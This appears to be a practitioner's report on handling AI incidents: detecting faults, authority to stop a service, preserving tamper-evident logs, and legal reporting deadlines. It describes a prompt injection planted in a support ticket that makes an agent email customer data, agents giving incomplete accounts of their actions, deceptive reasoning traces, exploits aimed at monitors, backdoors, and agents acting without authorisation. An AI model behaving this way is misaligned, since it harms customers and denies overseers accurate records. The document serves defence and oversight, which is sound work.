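When 0.8% of answers are bad, the complaint rate rises from 1% to 1.07%, which is easy to mistake for normal variation. When 16% are bad, it reaches 2.44%. The early reports Anthropic received were also hard to tell from ordinary feedback, and when complaints increased on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with the traffic change.

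Complaints are also scarce when software reads most of a model's responses. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, 15% of responses are wrong but people see only a tenth of those, so at most 1.5% of all responses can draw a complaint. An automatic stop set to trigger when complaints reach 3% of all responses would not do so until 30% of responses were wrong, even if everyone who saw a wrong response complained.

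Tests for particular faults can help. Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters before deployment and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems. OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy. These tests cover faults the companies have already seen, so both still need user reports to find new ones.

Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the software around the model:

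- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long pauses made the program appear frozen. It reversed the decision on 7 April, after users said they preferred better answers.
- On 26 March, it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. A bug cleared it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
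- On 16 April, it told Claude to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Wider testing found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The changes lasted 34, 15 and 4 days respectively. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the faults at first. Two unrelated experiments hid the memory bug from staff, and the engineers took more than a week to find and confirm its cause. Anthropic has since said that more employees will use the same version as customers. It also plans to gradually roll out changes that might reduce answer quality, so that a fault reaches fewer people before someone reports it.

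### Who may stop a profitable service

After staff recognise a fault, they can still lose time getting permission to act. Stopping a service immediately loses sales and angers customers, while nobody can see the harm that an early stop prevented. O'Brien and colleagues add that customers may move to competitors, or sue if their contracts do not allow the provider to withdraw a model. They note that Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days. Few other products depended on either, and they worry that companies will hesitate longer over a model that many customers rely on.

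The best time to decide who can pause or withdraw a system is before an incident puts revenue at stake. O'Brien and colleagues do not recommend one division of this authority, but they give precedents for sharing it. Any worker on Toyota's production line could pull the Andon cord to trigger a pause. Amazon adapted the idea for customer service, where support staff can withdraw a product from sale after reports of defects.

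Their scenario of wrong responses also covers who can decide to shut a model down. The model begins to misbehave after 01:00, and an automatic limit cuts off everyone except a few essential customers. By 05:00, the operations team has confirmed a serious problem, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team's lead consults the playbook and shuts the model down without asking them.

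The lead's authority works well in this story, but the exemption for essential customers does not. Those customers keep getting unrelated answers to about 15% of their requests until the shutdown. Wrong answers may be most dangerous for them, so moving them to an older system or human staff would have been safer than leaving them connected.

For the shop, a written rule could let the on-call engineer disable any tool or pause the agent for up to four hours without asking permission. The incident lead could take the agent out of service for longer, and the sales director would be told afterwards. Staff can have more freedom to act alone when an action is easy to reverse. Deleting the agent's stored data is hard to reverse and would destroy evidence, so it should require a second person's approval.

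Staff will use their authority to stop a service only if a reasonable mistake won't damage their careers. Microsoft argues that unnecessary escalation does little harm compared with late escalation. This applies more to waking a manager than to stopping a service, and even the manager may stop responding if most calls are false alarms. A company can limit the harm from both unnecessary and late escalation by reviewing mistaken stops for faults in the alarm or the rule, without blaming the person who acted.

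Contracts can weaken the rule. If the shop's provider has promised 99.9% availability over a 30-day month, it can be down for about 43 minutes before it breaks the promise. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exempting safety incidents from such promises, so that a provider is not tempted to restore a dangerous model to avoid paying compensation.

None of the three 2025 post-mortems explains who could order a stop, so readers cannot tell whether waiting for permission contributed to xAI's delay. OpenAI's account describes a similar conflict before launch, when the company gave more weight to good results from users than to testers' doubts. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user results look good.

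### What a deployer can do without the provider

The shop is a deployer and does not control the model, but it can disable the email integration, revoke the agent's credentials, edit its own prompt and pass tickets to human staff. These actions take minutes if someone has prepared them, and the shop can carry them out without reaching the provider.

Only the provider can change or withdraw the hosted model, or repair the servers that run it. It can also ban an attacker who is using several customers' products, and may notice a pattern that no single customer could see. But it does not know which email address belongs to which of the shop's customers, so the shop has to write that rule itself.

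The corrupted output in Anthropic's 2025 incident affected its own service but not the versions of Claude sold through Amazon and Google. A deployer with an account at either company could have avoided the fault without Anthropic's help by moving its traffic there, though it would first have had to recognise that the service was to blame. The routing bug did affect Amazon's customers, but at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there.

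In the 2026 case, Claude Code users could reverse the first change by selecting more reasoning, although most kept the new default. They could only report the bug that discarded Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says the users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the repairs possible.

A provider's fix can also cause an incident for the deployer, because withdrawing a model may stop the deployer's product from working. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that providers contact safety-critical customers first and agree on fallbacks with them in advance. The deployer needs an emergency contact at the provider and a record of the model version and request identifiers involved. Without these, the provider's engineers may spend the first hour looking for the requests that went wrong.

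## Logs, evidence and investigation

Once the shop has found the faulty requests, it knows where to look, but it still has to explain to two customers how their account details reached a stranger. An investigator must establish which model and prompt the support agent was running, which tools, permissions and credentials it had, what it did with them, and whether anyone instructed it to do so.

### What to copy before repairing anything

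Some of the records that answer these questions disappear during an ordinary repair.

| Question | Records that answer it | How the answer gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Which model was running? | Model version, settings, the provider's request identifiers | A rollback replaces the version |
| What did the model read? | The exact text sent to it, including the system prompt, the ticket and tool results | Staff edit the prompt or delete the poisoned tickets |
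| What could it reach? | Tools, permission rules and credentials as they stood at the time | Staff tighten the rules without saving the old ones |
| What did it do? | Every tool call with its full result, and the logs of the systems that received the calls | A rebuild wipes the server's local logs and files |
| What did it try to do? | Rejected tool calls, with the rule that stopped each one | The software logs only completed actions |
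| Why did it act? | Reasoning traces, planted text, the operator's instructions | A restart clears the agent's memory |

tianpan.co (2026), a practitioner's blog, sets a strict test for the second row: staff should be able to reproduce the model's input byte for byte. A summary would fail this test, and so might a cleaned-up copy, because planted instructions can hide in characters that a log viewer does not display. The blog also advises against sampling calls to tools that write, send, pay or delete. If the shop logged a random tenth of its agent's calls, it would have an 81% chance of recording neither of the two emails (0.9 × 0.9).

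Rejected calls can reveal an attack that succeeded only on a later attempt, so the software has to log each request before deciding whether to allow it. Odinn's *Event ledger*, the documentation of a small agent project, describes software that records the request, then the permission decision, then the result. If a crash leaves an approved request without a result, the investigator knows to check whether the action took effect.

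Default settings can also delete evidence. Inspect, an evaluation tool made by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can save checkpoints of a run. To save space, it deletes them once the evaluation completes successfully, unless the user chooses to keep them. But an agent can break a rule and still complete its task. A company that runs its product's agents on disposable machines faces the same problem, so an alert should trigger copying of the machine's data before the machine is deleted.

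The shop's engineer can disable the email tool immediately, since that erases nothing. She should then copy the sessions, prompt, tickets and permission settings before anyone installs the new address rule.

### Making a log hard to rewrite

SANS, a security training organisation, distinguishes in its readiness checklist between proving that nobody tampered with a record and finding no evidence of tampering. Proof requires preparation, starting with synchronised clocks. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) requires US federal agencies to synchronise their log timestamps to a traceable source. Suppose the shop's agent reads a poisoned ticket at 01:42:10 and sends an email four seconds later. If the mail server's clock is five seconds slow, the logs show the email being sent before the agent read the ticket, so the line planted in the ticket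 appears not to have influenced it.

Append-only storage accepts new records but refuses changes and deletions. Hash chaining helps reveal whether someone got around that restriction. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. Each record's fingerprint also depends on the record before it:

fingerprint = hash(contents of this record + fingerprint of the previous record)

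In this example the fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Time | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 01:42:10 | Agent reads ticket | 0000 | 8f2a |
| 2 | 01:42:14 | Agent requests email to outside address; check allows it | 8f2a | c41d |
| 3 | 01:42:15 | Mail server accepts email | c41d | 07be |

Suppose an intruder edits record 2 to show the customer's own address. The record's fingerprint changes to 9e33, but record 3 still contains the old fingerprint, c41d, and the mismatch exposes the edit. However, an intruder who controls the storage can recalculate records 2 and 3 to match, or delete record 3 and leave a valid chain of two. Odinn warns that its check does not protect against an intruder with that control. The shop can reduce the risk by sending the latest fingerprint every minute to a separate system that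 the agent's credentials cannot open. An intruder could then rewrite only the last minute of records without being detected.

A digital signature on a record is evidence of which system wrote it. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, propose a signed, hash-chained log of every enforcement decision, though they have not tested the design. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose a common format for signed records of messages, tool calls and reasoning traces. An agent that can use the signing key can sign false records, so the key needs to be kept where the agent cannot use it.

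A chain or signature can protect a record after the software writes it, but it cannot correct a record that was false when written. The logging software therefore has to run outside the agent's control too. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), CISA treats logging infrastructure as security-critical because an intruder who compromises it can corrupt evidence and prevent detection. CISA also warns against having an analytics platform process records on arrival and keep only the processed version. Swish Data, a vendor, summarises the related advice to collect records close to their source and preserve their provenance, meaning their origin and later history.

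### Checking the agent's account

The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar advises companies to check an agent's report of its actions against the logs of the systems it touched. Suppose the shop's agent, when asked, reports sending one email by mistake, but the mail server recorded two and the customer database recorded 40 account lookups under the agent's credential. Some lookups may be ordinary support work, but the shop now knows that the report was incomplete and has a list of accounts to check.

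Reasoning traces deserve similar caution. ASIS International's *How to Set-Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box* argues that traditional logs capture what an agent did but not why, which is a good reason to keep the traces. But a trace is model output, and the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, AI 800-4) lists deceptive behaviour as a barrier to monitoring, citing researchers who warn that a model could appear cooperative when it expects scrutiny. Investigators can use a trace to decide which logs to open. The PocketOS "confession" is weaker evidence than a trace because the model wrote it after the event, in answer to a question.

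The receiving system's log has a different weakness, because it usually identifies a credential but not who used it. Railway's log could show that the PocketOS deletion was ordered with a valid token, but the token alone could not show whether an agent or a developer had sent the command. Saul advises companies to list each AI system's roles, API keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before an incident. Giving every agent its own credential makes it much easier to match a logged credential to its user.

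Staff may also use AI to search the logs. Help Net Security reports that CISA classifies the output of such tools as derived data and wants agencies to preserve the link between that output and the original records, so that people can reproduce or challenge the result. If an AI summary puts the number of customers affected by the attack at two, the shop's lawyer should be able to open the records behind that number.

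### The October 2026 evidence practices

The guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA covers much of the same ground for organisations that train and evaluate advanced agents. According to the National Law Review, it asks them to:

- save whatever the investigation needs, such as the model's weights and earlier saved versions, the environment it ran in, logs from the sandbox and the network, and any action or tool call that a control rejected;
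- keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that are complete enough to reconstruct trajectories, tool calls and reasoning traces;
- have people verify the key facts, and cross-check them with models from outside the family of the model under investigation;
- check whether similar agents took part or had the same control failure.

A reviewing model from another family is less likely to share the blind spots of the model under investigation. Two reviewers that each miss 10% of important facts will both miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but the full 10% if they always miss the same facts. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so the real figure is probably somewhere in between. The agencies also warn that a model's output may contain exploits aimed at its monitor, which is one reason for a person to read the original log lines.

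The Mitiga co-founder criticises the guidance for naming four layers to monitor (the model, the software harness that connects it to its tools, the host and the network) but leaving out identity, meaning the tokens and access grants through which a deployed agent acts. The omission is narrower than he suggests, since the guidance tells operators to revoke credentials an agent has accessed and, as ExecutiveGov notes, refers to a separate report on protecting identity tokens. But his point matters to the shop, which has no access to the model's weights and may depend on identity logs for its best independent evidence.

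He also argues that companies delete logs too early. In three cases from laboratories' training and evaluation work, he puts the delay before detection, notification or confirmation at 72 days, 84 days and about four months. A victim that keeps logs for 90 days would have had six days to copy them in the 84-day case and would already have lost them in the four-month case. Vought's memorandum sets a federal minimum of six months of immediately searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones, which would cover all three. But its maturity scale requires only three months of searchable logs at the level agencies must reach within 320 days of CISA publishing its logging architecture.

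### Did anyone instruct it?

The guidance's definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection or by an intentionally backdoored model. The exclusion is meant to separate agents that depart from their task on their own from agents that an attacker has hijacked. The two need different long-term repairs, and developers who counted them together could not tell whether their agents were becoming harder to control.

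In the first hour, though, responders may not be able to apply the rule. The planted line in the shop's paused session does not prove what caused the two earlier emails. The agent might instead have confused two customers' addresses, so the engineer should record the cause as unknown.

Investigators can later replay the saved session to help determine whether the attacker's planted line caused the agent's mistake. They run the session many times with and without the line, supplying the recorded tool results so that the agent cannot send anything new. If the agent tries to send account details to a wrong address in 14 of 20 runs with the line and in none of 20 without it, the line is very probably the cause. But if it also makes the mistake in three of the 20 runs without the line, the agent has a fault of its own, which the attacker made worse.

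A replay must use the same model version, and it becomes less faithful once the agent makes a call it did not make originally, because there is no recorded result for that call. A single replay proves little, because the model's output varies between runs. Microsoft says that harmful behaviour can arise from a combination of training data, fine-tuning, user context and retrieved documents, so an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without finding a single defect. Responders should be able to record several probable causes and continue with the repair.

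Backdoors are harder to rule out. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams searched a model for a hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. Most deployers also lack this access. A deployer that sees no sign of injection therefore cannot confidently call an action uninstructed under the guidance's definition, because a backdoor could have caused it.

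Incidents with more than one cause are also hard to classify. If planted text asks for one customer's details and the agent sends details of 40 customers, the attacker instructed the first disclosure but arguably not the other 39. The shop could report both the injection and the agent's additional disclosures.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

Full logs from a support agent contain customers' names, complaints and sometimes payment details. Microsoft notes that minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs protect privacy but leave less evidence of what a user saw or how an attacker manipulated the system. It advises companies to reconcile privacy with the need for evidence before an incident occurs. The National Law Review gives similar advice about retention schedules and data-minimisation duties.

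The shop could keep full text for 30 days and a shorter record of each tool call for a year, with an automatic hold on any session that raises an alert. The hold would not cover the two emails the monitor missed, because they raised no alert. If the shop discovered them on day 72, it would still have a record of when and where they were sent, but the text containing the planted line would be gone. Keeping full text beyond 30 days for sessions in which the AI system sends messages, makes payments or deletes data would prevent most such losses without storing every conversation that long.

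Redacting personal data from logs can also remove evidence. A filter that masks every email address, for example, would hide the attacker's address too. Replacing each address with a consistent code lets investigators see that two emails went to the same unknown recipient, and a separate, restricted table can link the codes to real addresses. Even with coded addresses, timestamps and details of an agent's activity could identify its user, according to a warning cited by Rao and colleagues.

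Aggregated statistics expose less than detailed records. Some monitoring tools publish only general patterns of use, which might reveal a sudden rise in outgoing emails but could not show what happened to one customer. The shop can limit who reads the detailed records. At the highest maturity level on Vought's scale, staff receive access only when they need it, and retiring a log requires two approvals.

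Deletion also conflicts with hash chaining, because removing a customer's message from a record changes the record's fingerprint. The shop can store the message separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain, so that deleting the message leaves the chain intact. If the data is predictable, such as a phone number, anyone could recover it by computing the fingerprints of all possible numbers and finding the match. To prevent this, the shop can add a long random value to the data before computing the fingerprint, then delete that value along with the message.

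### Records that no single company holds

AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, draws on three workshops that NIST held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. It documents the problems participants described but does not measure how common they are. One problem is that logs are scattered across distributed systems. The shop's agent might use a model in one company's cloud, a database in another and a separate email service, so investigators need a shared session identifier to join the records. When several agents work together, communication delays make it impossible to capture all their states at the same instant. Employees who use AI through personal accounts may leave their employer with no record. Some participants also said it was unclear what to do once a monitor found an anomaly.

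NIST IR 8621, the November 2026 report on the agency's May incident workshop, says that monitoring networks, computers and identities may miss prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted "reasoning-layer telemetry", records of what happens between an agent's input and its actions. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to examine how logging should change and may update SP 800-92, its log-management guide, to cover model life cycles, provenance and forensic evidence.

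A deployer can log only the reasoning that its provider's interface returns. The provider, a reseller or a cloud company may hold the rest. The workshop participants called for contracts to include evidence commitments, audit rights and incident notification. A useful clause for the shop would require the provider to preserve the records behind a list of request identifiers as soon as the shop sends the list, before the provider's retention period ends.

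## Compliance work and legal reporting deadlines

By 02:40, the online shop's engineer knew that the agent had sent a stranger two emails containing customers' account details, but not why. If either customer lives in the EU, that knowledge probably started a 72-hour legal reporting deadline. Compliance staff therefore have to start work before the engineers have an explanation.

### The first hours

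The legal team usually begins by issuing a legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting anything that may matter to an investigation or a lawsuit. The hold has to reach whoever runs automatic deletion, and it should cover the messages that responders send one another. Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require a provider investigating a serious incident with a high-risk system to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The wording restricts investigations and does not plainly forbid an emergency stop, so an engineer could still disable a tool. The provider would have to inform the authorities before retraining the model to see whether the fault disappears.

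Staff then list the legal categories the event might fall under and mark each one "yes", "no" or "unknown". For the shop, personal data breach is "yes", injury and disruption of an essential service are "no", and cyberattack is "unknown" until someone establishes whether the planted line caused the emails. Staff should record a time and a reason for each answer, and set a time to review each "unknown". Most categories depend on an event's effects. EU privacy law, for example, covers the two emails whether an employee, a script or an AI agent sent them.

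An incident often affects more than the company's customers. It can also affect outside companies whose systems the agent reached and other businesses that use the same agent. At the shop, two customers are certainly affected, and 38 more may be, because the database recorded 40 account lookups under the agent's credential.

One named person should approve every external statement, including replies from customer service. Nobody can know at 02:40 that "no customer data was misused". It is safer to say "We have found two emails containing customers' details and have switched off the agent's email tool", because that will still be true if a third email turns up.

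Lawyers may also want to direct the investigation. In many countries, legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers from a court or an opponent. The National Law Review article points out that the October 2026 guidance does not mention privilege, and advises companies to structure investigations and after-action reports under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. But a company that shares a privileged report with another company may lose the protection. If staff keep a plain timeline of events separate from the legal analysis, they can share the timeline without disclosing the analysis.

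### When an organisation becomes aware

Most reporting deadlines run from when the organisation became aware of the incident, which may be long after it began. In its *Guidelines 9/2022* on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, treats a company as aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. The company may first investigate briefly to find out whether a breach happened.

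The 02:10 alert at the shop was for an email that software had held, so the shop then knew only of a near miss. It became aware of a breach when the engineer found the two earlier emails in the logs. The record should show when the alert arrived, when a person first opened it and when that person concluded that data had leaked. A regulator can then check whether the company counted the reporting deadline from the right time.

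None of the laws discussed below specifies whether an unread alert makes a company aware. It would be unworkable if every alert did, because the monitor in the earlier example raised about 10,000 false alarms a day and each would start a deadline. But a company cannot postpone its deadlines by leaving alerts unread. The Board warns that failing to act promptly on a possible breach may itself count as a failure to notify. The safest course is to count from when a person could first reasonably have confirmed the harm.

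Other laws define the start of the reporting period differently. Under California's law for frontier developers, the deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, while under the US rule for critical infrastructure it would run from when a company "reasonably believes" one has occurred. A reasonable belief may come before a discovery, so a company subject to several laws can avoid arguments about timing by counting every deadline from the earliest plausible start.

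### Reporting before anyone knows the cause

The first notice rarely has to state the cause of the incident. A GDPR notice covers the nature of the breach, the approximate numbers of people and records, the likely consequences, the steps taken and a contact point. Operations staff can supply most of this within hours. If they brief compliance staff only after the investigation is finished, the company may miss the deadline for lack of a figure that its engineers had on the first night.

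CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* set an even shorter deadline for US federal civilian agencies, which have one hour to report a compromise after their security team identifies it. They send their best estimate and update it as they learn more. The GDPR also lets a company supply information in phases, and Article 73 of the AI Act allows an incomplete first report.

On day two, the shop might report that it has confirmed two affected customers, that the total could be as high as 40, that the cause is unknown and that it has disabled the email tool. A week later, its investigators have matched 37 of the other 38 lookups to ordinary support work and linked the last one to a third email. The shop sends a supplement that gives the total as three customers, names the planted line as the probable cause and explains why the upper limit fell. It keeps both versions with their dates.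 The supplement is an update because the first notice gave a range. If that notice had said "two customers" without qualification, the shop would have to correct a false statement.

The Board says there is no penalty under the GDPR for reporting an incident that turns out not to be a breach.

### The main duties in December 2026

The table covers seven sets of rules and adds California's general data breach law, which applies to many more companies than the state's AI law does. Listed companies, banks and hospitals have further duties.

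| Duty | Trigger | Who tells whom | Deadline | Start of the clock | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | Provider tells the national market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Provider or, where applicable, deployer becomes aware | Not in practice; high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
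| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Developer tells the EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | Yes, for developers that signed |
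| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | Frontier developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | Developer discovers the incident, or the imminent risk | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | Developer tells an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Developer determines that an incident occurred, in the governor's summary | No; starts on 1 January 2027 |
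| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Company responsible for the data tells the privacy regulator | 72 hours where feasible | Company becomes aware | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Breach likely to cause a high risk to people | The same company tells those people | Without undue delay | No separate starting point | Yes |
| EU NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Incident with a significant impact on an essential or important service | Service operator tells the national cyber response team or authority | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month after the notification | Operator becomes aware of the significant incident | Yes, through national laws |
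| US critical-infrastructure rule (CIRCIA) | Substantial cyber incident; ransom payment | Covered company tells CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom | Company reasonably believes the incident occurred; payment | No |
| California data breach law | A stranger acquires listed types of personal data | Business tells residents, and the attorney general if more than 500 are involved | 30 days; attorney general within 15 days after that | Business discovers the breach or learns of it; residents receive notice | Yes |

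The EU Omnibus of July 2026 postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect until those rules apply. The Omnibus did not change how long providers have to report an incident.

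The code of practice is voluntary, but Article 55 of the Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets specific deadlines for its signatories to make these reports. Signatories also commit to providing an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

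SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply to most businesses. SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A critical safety incident under the law usually involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must report such deception even if nobody has been hurt.

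The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) still lacks a final rule. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026), CISA sent its final text to the White House on 1 October, and the review was still pending on 11 November. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), the rule is expected to take effect in early 2027 and to cover most companies in 16 sectors, including energy and financial services, unless they qualify as small businesses. Nobody outside government has seen the final wording, so the table relies on the statute and the 2024 proposal. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

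### One incident under several laws

A hypothetical electricity supplier has customers in one EU country and in California. It buys a customer service agent from a vendor, which built it on a frontier developer's model. The agent answers billing questions and, when a customer moves out, sends the smart meter a command to disconnect the supply.

On Friday 4 December 2026, the agent starts mixing up addresses. It disconnects occupied homes and emails final bills to strangers, attaching the identity check each customer completed when they joined. All times below are local to the EU country.

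- 14:00: a monitor raises an alert and software pauses the agent.
- 14:20: staff confirm that 6,000 homes in the EU country and 2,000 in California have lost power.
- 18:00: an engineer confirms that the emails exposed the data of 900 EU customers and 600 Californians, including the Californians' driving licence numbers.
- 19:20: power is back in every home.
- Saturday, 10:00: the supplier tells the vendor and the model's developer.

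| Duty | Clock starts | Due |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning | Friday 14:20 | Saturday 5 December, 14:20 |
| NIS2 notification | Friday 14:20 | Monday 7 December, 14:20 |
| GDPR notice to the regulator | Friday 18:00 | Monday 7 December, 18:00 |
| GDPR notice to customers, if the risk is high | Friday 18:00 | Without undue delay |
| Code of practice, report by the model's developer | Saturday 10:00 | 20 December, if the leak counts as a serious incident |
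| California notice to residents | Friday | 3 January 2027 |
| NIS2 final report | Monday, if the supplier sends its notification then | 7 January 2027 |
| California notice to the attorney general | The day residents receive notice | 18 January at the latest, if residents receive notice on 3 January |

The early warning is due first, on a Saturday afternoon, because weekend hours count toward the deadline. This short report has to state whether the supplier suspects a malicious or unlawful act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The supplier can say that it does not yet know whether anyone attacked the agent. The notification on Monday adds a first assessment of severity and impact.

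The supplier has to judge for itself whether the power cut is "significant" under NIS2, since member states have written the directive into national law in different ways. Significant incidents under the directive include those that cause severe operational disruption or considerable damage to other people. The power cut very probably qualifies, because it left six thousand homes without electricity for about five hours in December.

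Article 73 does not trigger a reporting deadline in 2026. It might not in 2028 either, because the Act treats AI in electricity supply as high-risk when it works as a safety component, and the vendor could argue that an agent for billing questions is not one. The power cut would also fail the Act's test for critical infrastructure, which requires serious and irreversible disruption. The national cyber authority would therefore receive a report within a day, but the AI authority might never receive one. There is a better argument for reporting the data leak, because the Act also covers breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, including data protection. The code of practice uses nearly the same list of incidents, so the model's developer faces this question in December 2026.

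The two privacy laws define personal data differently. The GDPR covers anything that relates to an identifiable person, including a name with an address and an electricity bill. California's breach law covers listed combinations, such as a name with a driving licence number. If the agent had sent the bills but not the identity checks, the supplier would still have had to notify the EU regulator about 900 people, but it probably would not have had to notify the 600 Californians.

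If CIRCIA were in force, its deadline would depend on the cause of the incident, which the supplier may not know within 72 hours. Under the proposed definition, a cyber incident jeopardises a system or its information "without lawful authority". An attacker who planted instructions for the agent would clearly lack authority. But if the agent confused two addresses, it used permissions the supplier had given it, and lawyers could argue either way. NIS2 avoids this problem because its definition covers any event that compromises the availability of a service.

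SB 53 does not apply to the supplier because it has trained no frontier model. If a Californian who relied on a home ventilator had died in the power cut, the model's developer would have had to decide whether this was a "loss of control of a frontier model" causing death. The law does not define loss of control. The developer could argue that its model made a mistake with a tool someone else gave it, while the family could argue that nobody had control of an agent that was cutting off homes on its own.

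### The voluntary practices of October 2026

A report to a cyber authority may leave out what was unusual about the incident. CISA's revised form asks about malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques and insider threats, according to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026). An agent that used valid permissions to disconnect homes without anyone telling it to doesn't fit well into any of these categories.

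NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) addresses this gap with three voluntary reporting practices. The agencies also stress that a control incident need not involve a cyberattack. It can be, for example, an unauthorised payment or unauthorised contact with outsiders. The National Law Review article summarises the three practices as follows.

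- Coordinate with affected parties. The organisation tells everyone whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including those the agents only passed through on the way to another target. It gives their responders timelines and transcripts, and shares lessons with model developers, evaluators and infrastructure companies.
- Notify government. The organisation first meets its legal duties, including any cybersecurity reports to CISA and law enforcement. It then voluntarily tells specialist centres at NIST and NSA about control incidents and near misses. These reports should concentrate on what the agent did without permission and why, and not only on which system it broke into.
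- Share information publicly. The Vanguard USA adds that the agencies want details to reach the public "as early as feasible", where appropriate.

Transcripts could help a victim a great deal because they may show how the agent found a credential and what else it tried, which the victim's own logs usually do not record. They may also contain other companies' data or a working attack method, so the sender has to edit them first. Because editing takes time, the sender can issue a short warning before the transcripts are ready.

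Including near misses makes the voluntary reports broader than most legal duties, but the guidance would not count the shop's held email as a near miss, because an attacker directed the agent. The email harmed nobody, and no law in the table requires a report about it. Other shops would still want to know about it, because it shows that planted text can hijack a support agent.

The agencies state that the document is not legal advice. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review nevertheless expect courts and insurers to use it as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. If they are right, a company that ignores the document's practices may have to defend that decision in a lawsuit, even if it broke no rule.

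### Guidance for laboratories, incidents at other organisations

The agencies wrote the document mainly for laboratories and say only that the practices "may also apply to deployers". Mitiga's co-founder objects in his TechRadar article that this leaves out the victims. He counts roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, all involving unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation. About half reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. Based on his own tally, he believes the true number is over 80.

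The objection is fair about the audience, but the document does consider outsiders. NIST, NSA and CISA tell laboratories to notify affected parties and advise them to create channels through which outsiders can report an incident. Both practices depend on the laboratory's conduct. An organisation that an agent has broken into doesn't learn of it until the laboratory notices and writes to it. In the case of Australia's government, this took OpenAI 84 days.

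He recommends that potential victims make sure a laboratory can find the right person to contact. A company can do this cheaply by publishing a security address on its website and having somebody read the messages. He also advises victims to treat the event as an ordinary intrusion and report it to CISA, the police, bodies in their own sector and any platform whose interface the agent abused. They can do this before they know whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent.

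NIST may fill some of the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the planned revision of SP 800-61 may have one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a second on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part would apply to the electricity supplier, whose agent did damage without any attack. NIST also intends to study what AI incident reports should contain.

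### Notice between provider and deployer

A contract can require one company to tell another about an incident when no law does. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, some participants in NIST's May workshop wanted contracts to require incident notices and to specify what each vendor is responsible for.

The GDPR already requires a vendor that processes personal data for a customer to report a breach to that customer without undue delay, but it sets no limit in hours. The customer's own 72 hours to notify the regulator generally start when the vendor tells it, so a slow vendor doesn't shorten the customer's deadline, but the people whose data leaked lose time. If the electricity supplier's vendor discovered the emails and took three days to tell the supplier, the supplier could lawfully notify the regulator six days after the discovery.

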